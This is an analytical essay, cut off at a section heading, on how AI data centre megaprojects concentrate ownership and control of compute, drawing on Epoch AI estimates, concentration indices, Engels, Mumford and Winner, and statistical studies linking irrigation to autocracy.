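# Concentration of power through large AI compute projects and whether they can be governed democratically

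## What AI compute is and what democratic control of it would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) compute is the stock of specialised chips that train and run AI systems, together with the buildings, electric power and networks the chips need. The chips sit in servers in large, cooled buildings called data centres. Since 2024 a few companies have built AI data centres on a scale previously associated with dams and power stations. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4 per cent of gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of estimates from a research group that works largely from satellite images and permits. Few organisations can pay for such projects, which raises the question of whether the projects concentrate control over resources and decisions and, if so, whether democratic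 institutions can govern them.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. Data centres are also measured by IT capacity, the electric power, in megawatts or gigawatts, available to their computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Epoch AI estimates that a site drawing one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a million American homes. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table, compared with 80,000 for the largest site in August 2024.

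Hyperscalers are the companies that own very large fleets of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Infrastructure researchers define a megaproject as one that costs a billion dollars or more, takes years to build and binds many parties for decades. A gigawatt data centre far exceeds the cost threshold, but it fits the rest of the definition less neatly because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years and their chips age fast.

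### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures as high as $50 billion for the same capacity. Servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership in Epoch's model. Much of the rest goes on mechanical and electrical systems (generators, transformers, backup power, cooling). *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an account of a report by the brokerage Bernstein, puts these systems at close to a third of total spending.

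To compare one-off capital spending with yearly running costs, Epoch AI multiplies each capital item by a factor that reflects its lifespan and the return investors expect. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility, so a dollar spent on servers counts as 24 cents a year. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, and running costs are only a tenth of that. Electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year, on Epoch's assumptions about price and use. An idle data centre therefore costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one. This favours firms that are already large, because the owner has to raise tens of billions of dollars before the first customer arrives and then find enough steady work to keep the machines full.

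It is much less clear whether a bigger site also computes more cheaply. Epoch's estimate of annual cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million when its researchers increased the size of the modeled site from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt. But they also changed the type of server and updated several prices in the same revision, so the drop does not measure the savings from size.

Scarcity adds to the advantage of early and large buyers. High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, so supply cannot quickly meet a jump in demand. Getting power is also slow. In the United States, requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build lines for a young company that might go bankrupt.

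A company can fund a very large build-out without having the cash if a richer company backs the financing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments service the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the deployment, promised to absorb losses on $30 billion of this debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest portion that Broadcom backs and wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it does not, though part of that gap reflects the order of repayment. Separate project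 companies borrowed another $15.2 billion for the buildings, and Google backs the rent.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, while The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, calls capital the primary bottleneck. Both may be right, for different borrowers. How the money was raised matters more for concentration. Outside investors supplied it, and they accepted these terms because two established technology firms lent their credit.

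### Why training pulls chips together

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it. At each step, the chips process a batch of data and work out which way to adjust those numbers. When many chips share a batch, each works out its own adjustment, and they have to pool the results before the next step can begin. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), training a frontier model has therefore depended on identical chips working in near-perfect synchronisation. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years with the plain version of this method.

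Dedicated cables would make it more feasible to train a model across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with spare power. The sites would process a batch in about 4.8 seconds. If pooling the results of each batch took no more than a quarter of a second, a 100-day run would lengthen by five days at most. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre has a delay of about 24 milliseconds, which would leave enough time to send the adjustments for a very large model if each link carried six petabits per second. That is thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost only about $410 million, less than one per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

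Epoch nonetheless expects firms to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough power for them. Connecting more sites creates more links that can fail, and building at 23 sites requires many sets of permits. A future training method might also need more communication than the cables allow. Douillard's team at Google DeepMind has developed a method that needs looser synchronisation and less bandwidth between distant sites.

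Spreading chips across sites does not by itself disperse control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" only for training across distant sites under one coordinating body, and treats "decentralised" training as separate. By that definition Epoch's 23 sites are distributed, despite the article's title, because one operator would still run all the chips across half a continent. Some groups have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet. That training was physically decentralised, but far smaller in scale than the gigawatt sites. The technical need for close links is therefore a stronger argument for one network under one operator than for one enormous building.

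### Two claims that people run together

The economics above support the claim that large compute projects centralise control of compute, although several parties share that control. For example, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana and Anthropic uses it. The economics do not establish the second claim, that control of compute becomes political power. That claim depends on further steps, each of which could fail.

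Other people must need the compute and have nowhere else to get it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Kak and colleagues, who judged in 2023 that, "with vanishingly few exceptions", start-ups and even AI research labs depend on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic's financing suggests this dependence has since changed form more than it has gone away.

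The holder must also be able to choose among users. AI firms already ration computing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes limits on how much a subscriber may use and software that sends easy questions to cheaper models. This rationing is based on cost, but it shows that firms can control access to computing. Whether any would do so for a political purpose remains an open question.

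The holder of compute must then turn others' dependence on it into influence over public decisions. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This is evidence of the industry's influence in Congress, but poor evidence about the role of compute in particular, since a firm may get a seat at a hearing through its money, expertise or fame.

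Finally, courts, regulators, elections and rival firms have to fail as counterweights. Whoever controls the most capable AI systems could skip most of these steps by using those systems to seize power outright, but that too requires that nobody can stop the attempt.

### Engels, Mumford and Winner

*On Authority*, Engels's 1872 essay against the anarchists, argues that large technical systems bring a form of rule with them. He defines authority as "the imposition of the will of another upon ours" and imagines a cotton mill that the workers own after a revolution. The cotton still passes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and everyone has to work to the steam engine's schedule. Daily questions about materials and methods are settled by a delegate or, if possible, a majority vote, and either way the individual has to give in. Engels says railways need the same kind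 of authority, and that on a ship in danger every life depends on instant obedience to one person. He concludes that abolishing authority in large-scale industry would mean abolishing the industry itself.

Engels's argument is good, but it proves less than its tone suggests. He shows that interdependent machinery needs binding decisions but not who has to make them, and he allows for a vote. A synchronised training run is a fair modern equivalent of the mill, because every chip must keep to one schedule. The need for synchronisation does not determine whether shareholders, a ministry or an elected board should set that schedule.

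Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argues that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Neolithic. Authoritarian technology is centred on the system, immensely powerful and unstable, while democratic technology is small in scale, relatively weak and durable. The authoritarian kind began with kings who organised thousands of people into work armies, for irrigation among other things (later scholars have tested statistically whether irrigation led to autocracy). It was vulnerable because it depended on human beings, who could disobey. Mumford argues that automation removes this weakness, and he counts the inventors of computers among "the pyramid builders of our own age".

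He also explains why people accept the arrangement. Modern systems distribute their goods widely, in what Mumford calls a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have a share of the product provided that nobody asks for anything the system does not supply. This applies fairly well to AI, since cheap access to a chatbot gives a person a share of what compute produces but no say over the compute. The essay is hard to assess as history because, as Mumford admits, it rests on interpretations that other scholars have not yet criticised. He calls it a warning rather than a prediction. His division of all technology into two kinds also leaves little room for a large system that the public runs well.

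*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) makes this sort of claim checkable by separating two versions of it. In the strong version, a technology requires a particular set of social conditions, as a practical rather than logical necessity, much as a car requires wheels. In the weaker version, a technology is strongly compatible with certain social relations but does not require them. Winner also distinguishes conditions inside the technical system from conditions in the society around it. The atom bomb is his clear case of a requirement, because it is so lethal that it requires a rigid chain of command. That requirement applies inside the system, however, and Winner thinks democratic states must work to keep it from spreading to the rest of public life.

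His account of the mechanical tomato harvester is closer to the economics of compute. The machine cost more than $50,000 and was economical only for large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. The high fixed cost reorganised the industry without anyone plotting it, with the help of a public university whose research had long favoured big farms.

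The two versions call for different evidence. An elected body or cooperative that has run a comparable system competently for years would refute the claim that the system requires a closed hierarchy. Supporting that claim would take serious attempts at alternatives that failed for technical reasons under more than one kind of government. Examples of centralised systems don't help, because the weaker claim of compatibility predicts them too. If the weaker claim is right, places with the technology should have more concentrated rule than similar places without it, but the comparison has to account for the possibility that concentrated rulers are more eager to build it. Winner raises this rival explanation when he asks whether a pattern comes from intractable properties of the technology or from a ruling group that imposes it for its own purposes. He also doubts that evidence can settle everything,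 since people disagree about what counts as practically necessary and about how much efficiency to give up for democracy.

On present evidence, a single synchronised training run seems to require one coordinating operator. This is a strong claim about the system's internal organisation. For society more broadly, one can claim at most that such a system is compatible with concentrated power, and that claim needs evidence from cases.

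### Can existing democracies do it?

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that neither democratic nor authoritarian states can hold the power of AI to account. He takes part of his case from the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz: companies move easily across borders, while enforcement falls to many small, under-resourced agencies; governments buy surveillance and security systems from the same companies and so have their own reasons for secrecy; and trade-secret law protects the remaining information. Veitch's more radical argument is that the distinction between legal and illegal conduct cannot be applied to autonomous AI agents, because they are not legal persons and do not respond to punishment.

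This last argument applies least to compute. A gigawatt data centre has an address, a grid connection, lenders and a landlord, and the law has categories for all of them, whereas software may be hard to tie to one jurisdiction. The points about companies are harder to dismiss, and they apply to data centre owners as much as to anyone.

Democracies have repeatedly intervened in infrastructure that private owners dominated, which refutes the sceptics' claim that they cannot act. The US Congress put railway rates under a federal commission in 1887, the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and Britain's post-war Labour government took the railways and the electricity industry into public ownership. But intervention can come late. Federal rate regulation began more than fifty years after the first American railways opened, and Winner warns that societies have the widest choice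 when a technology first arrives, before investment and habit fix it in place.

AI compute differs from railways in a way that weakens Winner's warning. Most of the money goes on servers, and Epoch estimates costs using server lifespans of three to seven years. The owner of a data centre therefore has to repeat the largest part of the investment every few years, so a legislature that missed the first decision gets further chances to act. But the land, the power connection and the customers' dependence last longer than the servers.

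### Five questions, and two kinds of power

Mumford's definition of democracy, "giving final authority to the whole, rather than the part", is a sound principle and too general to apply to a building in Ohio. Five questions make it specific enough to compare one project with another:

1. Who decides whether to build it?
2. Who owns it?
3. Who allocates its use?
4. Who can inspect it?
5. Who can stop or change it?

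Governance is democratic to the extent that the answers to these questions are bodies that the people affected can elect, question and remove, or private parties acting under rules that such bodies make and enforce. A project may do well on one question and badly on another. In Anthropic's build-out, a single-purpose company owns the chips and other companies own the buildings. Anthropic decides what to run, and Broadcom may take over the chip lease if Anthropic defaults. A public authority is involved mainly through permits and the grid connection, which give it a say on the first question and very little on the third.

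Reformers usually propose changing particular aspects of control over AI compute. Public compute, which a public body owns or pays for and allocates under public rules, changes ownership and use. Utility regulation leaves private owners in place but binds them with measures such as price controls, a duty to serve and equal treatment of customers.

Veto power is the ability to block a project, while allocation power is the ability to decide who may use compute, for what and on what terms. Winner draws a similar line between the yes-or-no choice to adopt a technology and the later choices about its design and arrangement. A public body can easily have one power without the other. A town council that can refuse a permit has a complete veto over one site, but the developer may build the same capacity in the next county. Epoch concludes from its study of the 23 sites that utilities which refuse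 multi-gigawatt connections are unlikely to hold back AI's growth. If the council approves the project, its bargaining position is weaker from then on, while the operator continues to decide whose work runs on the machines. The council can use its veto to negotiate terms on noise, water or tax revenue that may benefit residents considerably, but it gains allocation power only if the terms also cover how the compute is used. A public agency that hands out time on its own machines has allocation power over them but no veto over anybody else's.

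## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, mostly in TPUs, the chips Google designs itself.

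Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so the 71 per cent figure is an estimate. Its reliability depends on the steps used to produce it.

### How Epoch AI reconstructs ownership

Epoch AI estimates roughly how many chips each designer has sold by dividing its revenue by the average chip price that analysts and journalists report. It then assigns those chips to owners. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, because neither company seems to have delivered many to outside buyers by the end of 2025. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign.

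Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated each big buyer's share of that half, and both put Microsoft well ahead. Epoch compares these estimates with the companies' capital spending. The analysts' figures gave Meta about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI boom, so Epoch raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

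CoreWeave offers a good check on this kind of inference. It is the largest of the "neoclouds", new companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and it reports its electric capacity every quarter. Epoch used this to estimate how many chips CoreWeave had, then applied typical rental prices to estimate its 2025 revenue at $4.93 billion. The actual figure was $5.1 billion. The same check would not work for Google or Amazon because they have many other businesses.

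The estimate leaves out unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at Nvidia at the end of 2025, and counts chips as owned before they are installed. When outside investors own part of a data centre, Epoch AI may still attribute all of it to the technology company, so the figure is closer to a measure of control than of legal ownership. The unit, the H100-equivalent, is also rough because it reflects a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic and ignores its memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as 8-bit computing capacity. Another Epoch AI summary puts the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent, so the rise is more certain than the exact level.

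The age of the estimate is a bigger problem. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If that pace has held, chips sold since the end of 2025 make up roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in December 2026. It is less clear who bought them. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs, and Epoch AI expects it to own between 10 and 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026. Klein (2026) argues in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the AI developers are becoming hyperscalers themselves. But the existing hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, so their share could have risen or fallen.

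### From public to private owners

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. Each used AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system of its day. Companies' share of the total performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. Systems of mixed ownership account for the rest.

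The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. Adding one very large system could visibly change the shares. The shift toward private ownership is still believable, because governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the missing systems are more likely to be private.

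The performance of leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. Differences in spending explain much of this gap. The hardware of Colossus, the largest system in March 2025, cost xAI an estimated $7 billion, whereas the most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each. Academics can rent private chips, but Pilz and colleagues point out that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be too expensive for them.

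The shift also affects oversight, because a government knows what is in its own laboratory but may not know how much compute private companies run within its borders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report their largest systems and their total capacity. The best public figures currently come from researchers reading Nvidia's earnings statements.

### What a tenant gets and what the owner keeps

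The largest users of AI chips are often not the largest owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 to do research and to train and run their models. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs span wide ranges because their parent companies do not disclose how many of their chips the laboratories get.

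| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, with outside investors |

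OpenAI probably used the most AI compute but owned very little. Google owned about three times as much as OpenAI used, but about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest goes to uses such as recommending videos and advertisements.

Renting lets a developer use chips without buying them and spread its work over several providers, as OpenAI did by adding Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. During the contract, the developer decides which models to train and which customers to serve. Renting is still expensive. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

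When a rental contract ends, the owner of the chips keeps them and can choose the next tenant and set a new price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The owner, xAI, makes models that compete with Anthropic's. Google also supplies Anthropic with compute and competes with it.

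A chip owner sometimes also runs its tenant's product. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and OpenAI shares in the revenue but does not operate the chips. Counting those chips as OpenAI's might raise its total by about a quarter.

Two private parties therefore control how a rented data centre is used, since the owner chooses the tenant and the tenant decides what to run. Owners and tenants also depend on each other. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and an owner that evicted a tenant of that size would have to find another to pay for a very expensive building and its ageing chips. This probably protects large developers better than small ones.

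### Nvidia as supplier

While chips are scarce, both Nvidia's prices and its choice of customers affect who gets them. Its largest customers pay an estimated 5 to 10 per cent less per server than neoclouds do. But Nvidia does not want to depend on five buyers, several of which design rival chips. Epoch AI says Nvidia supports neoclouds, and invests in some of them directly, to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. The commercial interest of Nvidia, itself a dominant supplier, is thus one of the stronger checks on concentrated ownership.

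Nvidia has less control over a chip once it sells it, because the buyer decides who may use it. Google's TPUs also limit Nvidia's influence. Epoch AI reports that TPU shipments from Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. But both Nvidia and Google rely on Taiwan, where manufacturers do the final packaging of nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

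### How concentrated is that?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It ranges from near zero in a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 in a monopoly.

Epoch AI's figures are enough to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, within a fairly narrow range. At the end of 2025, Google had about 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold, and Meta had about 2.3 million. Their shares of 25 and 11.5 per cent add 625 and 132 points to the index. If the five hyperscalers had 71 per cent, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had the remaining 34.5 per cent. An even split among these three would add the fewest points, about 397. Epoch AI says that each top hyperscaler owns more than all Chinese companies together, which have just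 over 5 per cent, so the most uneven split would give two of the three about 5 per cent each and the third 24.5 per cent, adding about 650 points. The five together therefore contribute between 1,150 and 1,410 points.

The index depends on how the 29 per cent held by "other" owners is divided among them. If all of them are tiny, they add almost nothing. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.3 per cent. If no other company in the group is bigger, the group adds at most about 125 points. So the index lies between roughly 1,150 and 1,530.

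Ownership of AI compute is moderately concentrated by both US and European merger standards. The 2023 guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the Department describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines used 1,000 and 2,000 as their main dividing lines.

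This value is lower than one might expect when five companies own 71 per cent, but it needs careful interpretation. Authorities apply the index to firms that compete for the same customers, mostly to judge mergers. The world's stock of chips is not a market in that sense, because Meta has no cloud division and Google keeps many of its chips for itself. The index also does not reflect shared interests, and five companies that want the same thing from a legislature may act much like one.

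The result also depends on which layer one measures. For use, the medians in the table and Epoch's rough figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 give a total of only about 325 points for the five developers, though this ignores Google's and Meta's other uses. For supply, Nvidia's share exceeds half, so its square alone exceeds 2,500 points. The design of AI chips is far more concentrated than their ownership, and a policy aimed only at data centre owners would miss this.

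### Distribution by country

About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures are based on customs records. The American share is growing, and was 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's chips by number, but they are less powerful.

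Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, while 10 per cent ends up in China. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute into China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5 and 13 per cent.

The largest sites show the same imbalance. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which uses Epoch's data, counts more than 60 very large AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. All these sites together account for about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Most AI chips are therefore in smaller data centres that would not be called megaprojects, though the same companies may own many of them.

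One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that it has up to 286 megawatts of IT capacity for AI. It has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, by then the world's largest site, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The images also show that villages were demolished to make way for data centres in the area. China has plenty of electricity but is short of good chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate Huawei's total compute output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

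Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts these rentals at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as much as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 on Epoch's figures. American rules generally allowed such rentals. In November 2026 the US government moved to block both smuggling and renting, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Chinese companies' access to rented chips can thus depend on the US government, even though many of the chips are outside the United States.

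In May 2025 the governments of the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate a one-gigawatt part, called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia chips. The United States began requiring licences to export such chips to the Emirates in 2023. Pilz and colleagues mention Emirati investment among several national efforts and observe that the United States could block the supply of chips to foreign projects that threatened its dominance in computing.

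Refusing a licence blocks new and replacement chips, but installed chips keep working, so a refusal takes years to have its full effect. The American operators could shut the site down quickly by ending service to customers, by choice or on orders from Washington, and the Emirati side could do so by cutting the power or taking over the building. The only elected government with real leverage over the campus is the American one, which is not accountable to the people who live there.

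Buyers elsewhere have few alternatives. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. On present numbers, the United States is already far ahead, but private companies own most of the chips, so this lead does not in itself give American voters any control over them.

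### How much escapes the largest companies

Epoch AI concludes that the five leading developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, which is the most direct evidence against tight control. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and work in biology, robotics and other fields. But some of these other users belong to the hyperscalers, and many of the others rent from them.

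New cloud companies, or neoclouds, are a real but small alternative. CoreWeave says, citing an outside estimate, that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. It has 4.3 per cent of world compute, about a sixth of Google's share. In 2025, Nvidia earned 15 per cent of its data centre revenue from "sovereign AI", its label for projects that build up the computing power of countries other than the United States. National governments promote these projects, but companies usually own them.

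Cheaper and openly available models weaken the link between owning compute and having access to AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on whatever chips they can find. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A customer cut off by a model developer would therefore lose less than it once would have. But the customer still needs chips, so open weights reduce dependence on model developers more than dependence on the owners of data centres. They also do little for anyone who wants to train a model to compete with the best, because that takes far more compute than running one.

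OpenAI and Anthropic may leave a shrinking share of the world's compute to everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20 per cent share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. Epoch calls this calculation naive, and the companies may well be unable to sustain that growth. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, and once the two companies were using most of the world's compute, they could grow no faster than chip production allowed.

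## Irrigation and roads: statistical studies of public works and autocracy

The claim that control over a vital physical system turns into political power is much older than computing. In the best-known version, *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the German-American historian Karl August Wittfogel argued that large irrigation works produced despotic states. Canals, dams and flood defences need thousands of labourers, and the officials who direct them can use the same apparatus to collect taxes and raise armies. Farmers in a dry country also cannot easily defy whoever controls their water. Wittfogel's examples include ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, India, China and the civilisations of Mexico and the Andes. He treated Japan differently because farmers there irrigated without large shared works.

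The main objection, which the anthropologist Robert Carneiro raised in 1970, is that full states existed in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico well before large-scale irrigation did, so the need to manage canals cannot have created them. Many specialists dismissed the book, some also because Wittfogel, a former communist, aimed it partly at the Soviet Union. But Carneiro accepted that large irrigation works added to the power of existing states. That leaves the narrower question of whether societies that depended on irrigation ended up with more autocratic governments.

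### Irrigation potential and democracy scores

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, were to their knowledge the first to test this statistically. They used irrigation potential, a measure of how much extra water would add to harvests given the climate and soil, instead of comparing how many canals countries had. Strong rulers may be better at building canals, in which case autocracy would cause irrigation, and there are no reliable historical figures on irrigation by country.

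The data come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which divides the world's land into cells half a degree wide. For each cell, the organization's researchers check whether the soil, temperature and sunlight allow crops, and whether rain or a nearby source provides water. They then estimate the harvest with rain alone and with as much water as the crops can use. Bentzen and colleagues define a country's irrigation potential as the share of its arable land on which irrigation would more than double the harvest. Egypt scores 1, Argentina 0.42 and Denmark 0.

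They set the threshold at doubling because premodern irrigation was expensive and because it best matched actual practice in 312 farming societies that ethnographers had described. But the correlation between potential and actual irrigation was only 0.31, so the measure is only a rough guide to which societies irrigated.

The regression has a simple form:

democracy score = a + b × irrigation potential + controls + error

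The score comes from the Polity IV database, which rates governments from −10 to +10, and Bentzen and colleagues averaged it over 1991 to 2010. The coefficient b is the estimated difference in score between a country with full irrigation potential and one with none. It was −9.7 across 160 countries without controls, and −5.8 when they allowed for differences between continents. With further controls, including rainfall, oil production and income, it was mostly around −7. In the published version, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) put the gap at about six points.

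They illustrate the size of the effect with Algeria and Turkey, which scored 2 and 7 for democracy in 2010. Algeria's irrigation potential is 0.79 and Turkey's is 0.08. Multiplying the difference by seven gives about five points, which is the whole gap between their scores. The example no longer fits, because Turkey's government has since become much less democratic while its soil and rivers have hardly changed. The estimated effect is an average across 160 countries, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

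Dry countries may differ from wet ones in many other ways, so comparisons at a smaller scale are useful. The published version reports similar results across regions within countries. The working paper also compares 770 premodern farming societies, most of which ethnographers described in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It records whether each society had an elite that owed its position to control over scarce resources, particularly land. After controls for continent and language group, full irrigation potential raised the probability of such an elite by about 32 percentage points. That is a big effect, but only 40 of the 770 societies had such an elite, so the result depends on few cases.

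Bentzen and colleagues think that irrigation often benefited a landed elite, whereas Wittfogel thought it benefited a despot. Wealthy families could afford the high fixed cost of a water system, and whoever guarded the stretch near the source controlled the water supply of everyone downstream. The researchers quote a geographer's account of Persia in the 1920s, where a rich family would buy desert land, pay for the water system and attract hundreds of tenants, who were then "easily reduced to virtual slavery".

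Irrigation also made harvests easier to predict. Egyptian officials could estimate yields from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes in advance, so they had less reason to bargain with taxpayers. Absentee landlords could also tell how much their tenants should have grown. Bentzen and colleagues argue that these elites had a lot to lose from democracy and the means to resist it. The published version finds that dependence on irrigation predicts unequal land ownership. According to ScienceNordic's *Irrigation is the source of inequality*, the team measured this with farmland data from the early to mid-twentieth century. The finding fits their argument, although autocratic rulers may also have given land to their allies.

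Regimes cannot choose their climate, so the design rules out autocracy as a cause of irrigation potential. A dry climate could still lead to autocracy in other ways. For example, arid land also favours herding and exposes farmers to raids by nomads. If these things affected later politics, the regression would include their effect in its estimate for irrigation. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the works. A field that a farmer could water from a private well counts the same as one that needs an imperial canal, so the study is weaker evidence about megaprojects than about dependence on water.

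Bentzen and colleagues do not think that irrigation has much direct effect today, either. They find it implausible that Sweden would turn autocratic if its climate came to resemble Egypt's. They argue that irrigation shaped landownership and power over many centuries, which made some countries less receptive to democracy when it spread after 1800. The evidence supports the weaker of Winner's two claims, that a technology can be compatible with concentrated rule without requiring it.

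### Canals that farmers run themselves

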